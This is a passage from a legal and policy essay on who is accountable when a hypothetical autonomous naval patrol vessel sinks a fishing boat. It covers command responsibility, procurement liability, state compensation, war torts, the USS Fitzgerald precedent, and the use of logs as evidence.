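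Their solution gives an awkward result for the patrol vessel. A lieutenant who honestly mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker does not commit the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, so the captain has no crime to answer for under Article 28. If only the outward act counted, the captain could be guilty when the vessel makes that mistake and, to be consistent, when the lieutenant does. That would extend the doctrine far beyond the atrocities for which courts developed it. The impaired soldier is a different case if he means to kill people he can see are civilians.

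Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that the captain would be guilty of neglecting a duty, not of the killing. The Yugoslavia tribunal took this view of command responsibility, whereas Article 28 describes commanders as responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes. The tribunal's view would make a conviction less harsh, but a conviction would still require that the captain failed to prevent or punish something that counts as a crime.

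The requirement of knowledge is easier to apply to machines. Buchan and Tsagourias say that not understanding the technology does not excuse a commander. If a weapon has mistaken a civilian target for a military one in an exercise, or a technical report has shown its software to be defective, its commander should have known of the danger. So should a commander who failed to install a software upgrade they had that would have helped the weapon distinguish civilians. However, a court could not infer knowledge from a stream of data too large or too fast for anyone to read.

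Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think that the "should have known" standard becomes impossible for a commander to meet when autonomous systems carry out many tasks within a mission. They would replace it with a test of whether the commander acted reasonably. Armed forces would then have to train enough officers in when and where a system may be used, because otherwise no peers could judge what was reasonable. But a court applying "should have known" already asks what a reasonable commander would have known, so the training is the more useful part of their proposal.

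Nobody can punish the vessel, but the ICC's judges in the Bemba case defined "repress" to include restraining and holding back. A captain could therefore satisfy the duty to repress by withdrawing the vessel and having the fault corrected. Buchan and Tsagourias even suggest that a commander who has lost contact with a weapon inside an enemy's network might have to warn the enemy about it. Similarly, the captain would broadcast a warning to the fishing fleet as soon as the link to the vessel failed.

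Courts have so far refused to hold new commanders liable for crimes committed before they arrived. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and think a new commander who learns of an earlier crime has a duty to have the weapon reassessed, reprogrammed or taken out of service. Navies change captains every year or two, so this could matter a good deal. Even under the courts' rule, a new captain who knew about the first sinking and sailed with the same software would have a weak defence after a second.

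### Control as what a commander must be able to do

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, starts with what commanders must do to keep their forces within the law, and argues that designers must make weapons that allow them to do it. This approach avoids the question of whether a weapon can be a subordinate. From it, he defines "meaningful human control" as commanders' ability to understand what a weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

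He imagines an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a human would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic, set up roadblocks to keep civilians out, and reserve crewed helicopters for the towns. If the enemy may jam the link, the commander must be able to decide beforehand whether the weapon will keep attacking when that happens. If it has no such setting, the commander should plan as though it were out of contact from the start.

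By this standard, the patrol vessel's designers were at fault if they gave the captain no way to choose what the vessel would do without a link. If they provided a way to choose, the captain was at fault for not using it, unless the approval reserved that choice for someone more senior.

Miller also answers a common objection, that a commander may use a well-tested weapon with every reasonable limit and the weapon may still do something nobody could have foreseen. He accepts that the commander would not be liable. But he says this can happen only the first time, because afterwards the failure is foreseeable, and that the same is true of a satellite-guided bomb whose guidance fails.

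This is too optimistic about learned software. A vessel that sinks a trawler at dusk may later sink a pilot boat in fog for an unrelated reason, and each captain could say that nothing of the kind had happened before. But Miller concedes that if investigators cannot find out why a weapon made an unforeseen decision, commanders will probably have to restrict its use severely or stop using it. The navy could not then close the inquiry without an explanation and send the vessel back to the same coast.

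### The captain's own liability for sending the vessel

Prosecutors do not need a guilty subordinate if they can show that the captain used the vessel to commit a crime. A captain who sends it out to kill fishermen is as guilty as one who shoots them. If the captain had no such purpose, the ICC requires knowledge that deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which its judges interpret as virtual certainty. Buchan and Tsagourias note that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, does not meet the court's mental requirements.

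The vessel's trial figures show how hard virtual certainty is to apply to a machine. Suppose it wrongfully fires on 1 civilian boat in 200, the highest rate that is plausible after 600 clean trials, and meets 40 a day with no link. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful attack in n encounters is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

If the vessel had a 0.5% chance of wrongly attacking each fishing boat it met, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 94% over a two-week patrol with 560 encounters and about 99.8% over 30 days with 1,200 encounters. A captain who knew that rate could be practically certain that the vessel would sink a fishing boat that month, while still expecting any particular boat to be safe. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the probability for the month would be only about 11%. The clean trials are compatible with both rates, so they could not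 prove that the captain knew a wrongful attack was coming. If a weapon's error rate were better documented, a court might have to decide whether to assess the captain's knowledge for each encounter or for the whole deployment.

Some other law requires only recklessness for guilt. When the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. A captain who knew that the vessel was likely to attack fishermen and sent it anyway might be guilty under that test but not under the ICC's. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that even recklessness is difficult to prove when a machine has misread its sensors or learned something unexpected. Proving it would be easier if the captain had received a written warning.

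Ordinary military law also covers failures less serious than war crimes. In the United States, a court martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for neglecting a duty the officer knew about or reasonably should have known about, even if the neglect was unintentional. This charge fits a captain who failed to read the vessel's operating limits much better than a charge of attacking civilians does.

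Whether the charge is recklessness or negligence, a court has to know what a careful commander would have found out. An international political declaration requires commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes this to mean that they make conscious decisions for the situation at hand, informed by what the system does, their training on it, the target, the surroundings and the law of war. Miller quotes Michael Meier, a senior law of war adviser to the US Army, who would begin with what the weapon was designed to do and what testing has shown it does reliably.

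Before sailing, the patrol vessel's captain should therefore have found out which local boats the trials included, how often the vessel raised false alarms, whether anyone had reported a fault in this version of the software, and what the vessel would do without a link. A captain can learn all this from documents and a briefing, without reading any code.

Courts would find it easier to judge a commander if armed forces wrote such standards down. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, argued in 2026 that published Australian doctrine did not yet specify the standard for a commander who authorises a strike recommended by an AI system. Its example is an officer with 90 seconds to decide, a model supplied by an ally, and a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has to improvise a procedure, and if the strike went wrong, a court would have to decide afterwards what standard to apply.

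### Moving liability to those who approve the weapon

Corn argues that the criminal law should concentrate on the official who approves an autonomous weapon rather than the field commander, because the commander can do so little to shape the weapon's judgement. Under his proposed "procurement responsibility", the official would be criminally responsible if the weapon violated the law of war and the approval process had been objectively inadequate to ensure compliance.

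Corn wants this burden to fall on officials with the power to decide, not on their technicians or legal advisers. He expects officials who face prosecution for foreseeable failures to demand better evidence before they sign. He also admits that procurement officials rarely command anyone, which is a serious difficulty because the doctrine as it now stands cannot support the change. He therefore relies on the doctrine's purpose, which is to prevent foreseeable violations.

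Jenks and Roff's version, "acquisition accountability", applies to the people responsible for reviewing a weapon and validating that it complies with the law, who could include some of the advisers Corn would exempt. They argue that if a violation was objectively foreseeable, acquisition officials "and not the commander" should face criminal liability.

Those last words go too far, because the official and the captain may both be able to foresee a failure. An official may have approved the patrol vessel knowing that the trials included no trawlers, and the captain may have watched it mistake trawlers for attackers all spring. Clearing the captain because the official was also at fault would remove a good reason for captains to report such problems. Prosecuting officials could also lead them to collect so many signatures that no one person appears to have made the decision.

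In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose extending liability much more widely. They focus mainly on systems that recommend targets to humans, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel. They want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" whose commanders include developers, procurement officers and operators as well as military officers. They would also treat the systems as "digital co-perpetrators", so that people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely could be liable as accessories.

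Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon from command responsibility, because none of them has effective control over it in the field. They make an exception for a programmer who in practice shares control with the commander, for instance by making the final decisions about how the weapon operates while the commander uses it without question. This fits the doctrine better than treating the vessel's developer as a commander, since the developer cannot order it back to port. An engineer ashore who changed the vessel's targeting rules during a patrol would be a more plausible candidate for command responsibility.

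A legislature could hold careless officials criminally liable without stretching command responsibility to cover them. It could make it a crime to approve an autonomous weapon without the tests that regulations require, or to conceal a known danger from those who approve it. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the official or engineer did, but not that a vessel committed a crime or that an office in the capital commanded the vessel.

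### What the state owes the families

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a party to a conflict that violates the rules to pay compensation if the case demands it.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) suggests that an autonomous weapon's unpredictable actions are difficult to attribute to a state if no human specifically directed them. This is unconvincing for the patrol vessel, because the navy is part of the state and it armed the vessel, approved it and sent it to that coast. Proving that the sinking broke the law would be harder. If the navy took every feasible precaution, and the vessel made a mistake that a careful crew might also have made, there may have been no violation and so no duty to pay.

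Families who go to court themselves face further obstacles. The Lieber Institute article mentions state immunity, which stops courts from hearing many claims against governments, and the secrecy of a weapon's design and training data. The families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that made the Aegis system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because US law bars claims arising from combat in time of war, and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not accept legal liability.

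American contractors have another defence, which also applies in peacetime. Injured people generally cannot sue a contractor over a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The developer of the patrol vessel would lose this defence if it hid known dangers involving unfamiliar boats.

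In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed a different remedy. She argued that criminal law is the wrong tool for harm that nobody intended, and that states should be liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. She compared autonomous weapons to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which accidentally injured so many people that courts developed modern tort law in response. Her original proposal covered only serious violations of the law of war. In 2022 she extended it to lawful acts that harm civilians, so the fishermen's families could claim without showing that the navy had broken the law.

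Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, meaning liability without fault, as a basis for criminal accountability. The rule is harsh when the penalty is prison, but much fairer when a state pays for the damage done by a weapon it benefits from. Because the treasury would have to pay for each mistake, the navy would also have a reason to find out how often its vessel errs.

The main weakness of war torts is that they do not yet exist. States would have to agree to pay for harm that they can now lawfully inflict without paying, and those with the largest number of autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most. A rich state might also come to treat compensation as a fee for risking other people's lives, which is a reason to keep criminal liability for people who knowingly take such risks.

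### Accountability without a crime

The navy can act against the captain long before any of these claims is settled. James Kraska, a professor of international maritime law, argues that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap because a military commander is always directly and individually accountable for the weapons and methods the force uses. The commander answers to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political and institutional sanctions as well as legal ones.

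The collision of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald shows how this works when the captain made none of the immediate decisions. Pyle recounts how the ship was crossing busy shipping lanes near Japan in the early hours of 17 June 2017, after the captain and his second-in-command had gone to bed. Navigation rules required the Fitzgerald to keep clear of three approaching ships. The officer in charge of the bridge discussed the situation with a junior colleague and decided not to turn for one of them, the ACX Crystal, partly because they had misidentified it. They recognised the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors. The officer had not called the captain, although Navy procedures required it.

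The Navy removed the captain from command, along with commanders at three higher levels, who had not been aboard. Such a removal is an administrative measure and requires only that a superior has lost confidence in the officer. The criminal cases were less conclusive. The officer in charge of the bridge pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also charged the captain, at first with negligent homicide. It dismissed the remaining charges in 2019 for reasons unrelated to their substance, and censured him in a public letter.

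Pyle reports that the captain was charged partly because he had failed to create a culture that could have prevented the collision. Filler explains that the Navy removes captains who fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. The patrol vessel has no culture, but its captain can still prepare for absence by setting what the vessel does without a link, rehearsing a lost link with the gun locked, and making sure that the staff ashore know when to call.

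Pyle imagines the Fitzgerald's captain leaving an automated system in charge of the bridge, with the same result, and argues that his responsibility should not change. She asks why the Navy, which holds captains responsible for unpredictable officers, should expect less of them when they use a machine with predictable programming. Learned software may be less predictable than an officer, which weakens this argument, but the conclusion still holds because the captain chose to leave the system in charge. Pyle accepts that a captain might bear less responsibility if a superior ordered the use of a system against the captain's advice.

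An inquiry into the patrol vessel should also examine the decisions of the captain's superiors, as happened in the Fitzgerald case. If a fleet commander sent the vessel to a coast that its trials had not covered, removing only the captain would leave the worst decision unexamined.

Kraska is right that somebody always has to answer, but they answer to the commander's superiors. The fishermen's families have no right to question the captain and may never learn what the inquiry found. The superiors also have reasons to be lenient, especially if they approved the weapon. Kraska's account removes the gap in military accountability but leaves open the philosophers' argument that nobody may deserve the blame.

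### What logs can prove

A court, an inquiry and a claims office would need to know what happened after the link failed, with no surviving witnesses to ask. The vessel's log could record when contact ended, which software version was running, what the sensors detected, how the software classified the boat, which limits were in force and when the gun fired. Earlier entries could show which warnings the captain had received and how the captain responded.

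Investigators could also replay the sensor data through a copy of the same software. If the copy again classifies the boat as hostile, they can alter one feature at a time, such as its speed or shape, and see which changes the classification. No one can replay a lieutenant's decision this way. Filler even says that decisions made by AI systems can be easier to trace than human ones, because the systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected.

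He also insists that "traceability" is not accountability. A log can show that a warning appeared on the captain's screen at 14:05, but not that the captain understood it. It can also show that the vessel scored the boat 0.94 for hostility, but that score does not mean that 94% of such boats are hostile, or that a reasonable officer would have accepted it. A court has to use other evidence, including training records, trial reports and what other captains did, to judge what the captain should have known.

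Navy Regulations already require ships to keep logs, but who has to keep the rest of these records is less clear. The Cove proposes that units write a report after each strike that an AI system recommended, recording the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Each unit's procedures would specify who convenes the review and how long to keep the records.

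The navy should be responsible for preserving evidence from the patrol vessel, because it owns the vessel and can order people to keep that evidence. The captain should secure the log as soon as the vessel returns. The developer should keep a copy of every software version it has supplied, since investigators cannot replay an encounter without the right one. But neither the captain nor the developer should hold the only copy of the log, because either could be to blame. The vessel could send its records to an independent safety office whenever it has a link, and store any unsent records in a recorder that would survive a sinking. If the log disappears, an inquiry should ask who was responsible for protecting it, and should not count the missing evidence in that person's favour.

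### Who answers for the fishing boat

The table applies these rules to the original sinking, in which the captain meant no harm and had never asked what the vessel would do without a link.

| Who | What they answer for | To whom | On what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, within the navy | The loss of the fishing boat, and the decision to send the vessel there with those settings | The fleet commander and a board of inquiry | The vessel was under the captain's command; removal requires only a loss of confidence |
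| Captain, in a criminal court | Neglect of duty, or an unlawful attack | A court martial, or a court that tries war crimes | Negligence can be enough for dereliction; the ICC would need intent or virtual certainty, or would have to accept the vessel as a subordinate |
| Approving official | Accepting the vessel for that coast and allowing it to fire without a link | Superiors and the legislature; a criminal court if Corn's proposal became law | The failure was foreseeable and the review was inadequate |
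| Developer | Hidden faults, skipped checks and false assurances | The navy under its contract; the families only if a court will hear them | The developer broke the contract or concealed a danger that it knew about |
| State | The conduct of its navy | The fishermen's government, and the families if national law allows | The attack violated the law of war; under Crootof's wider proposal, the attack harmed civilians |
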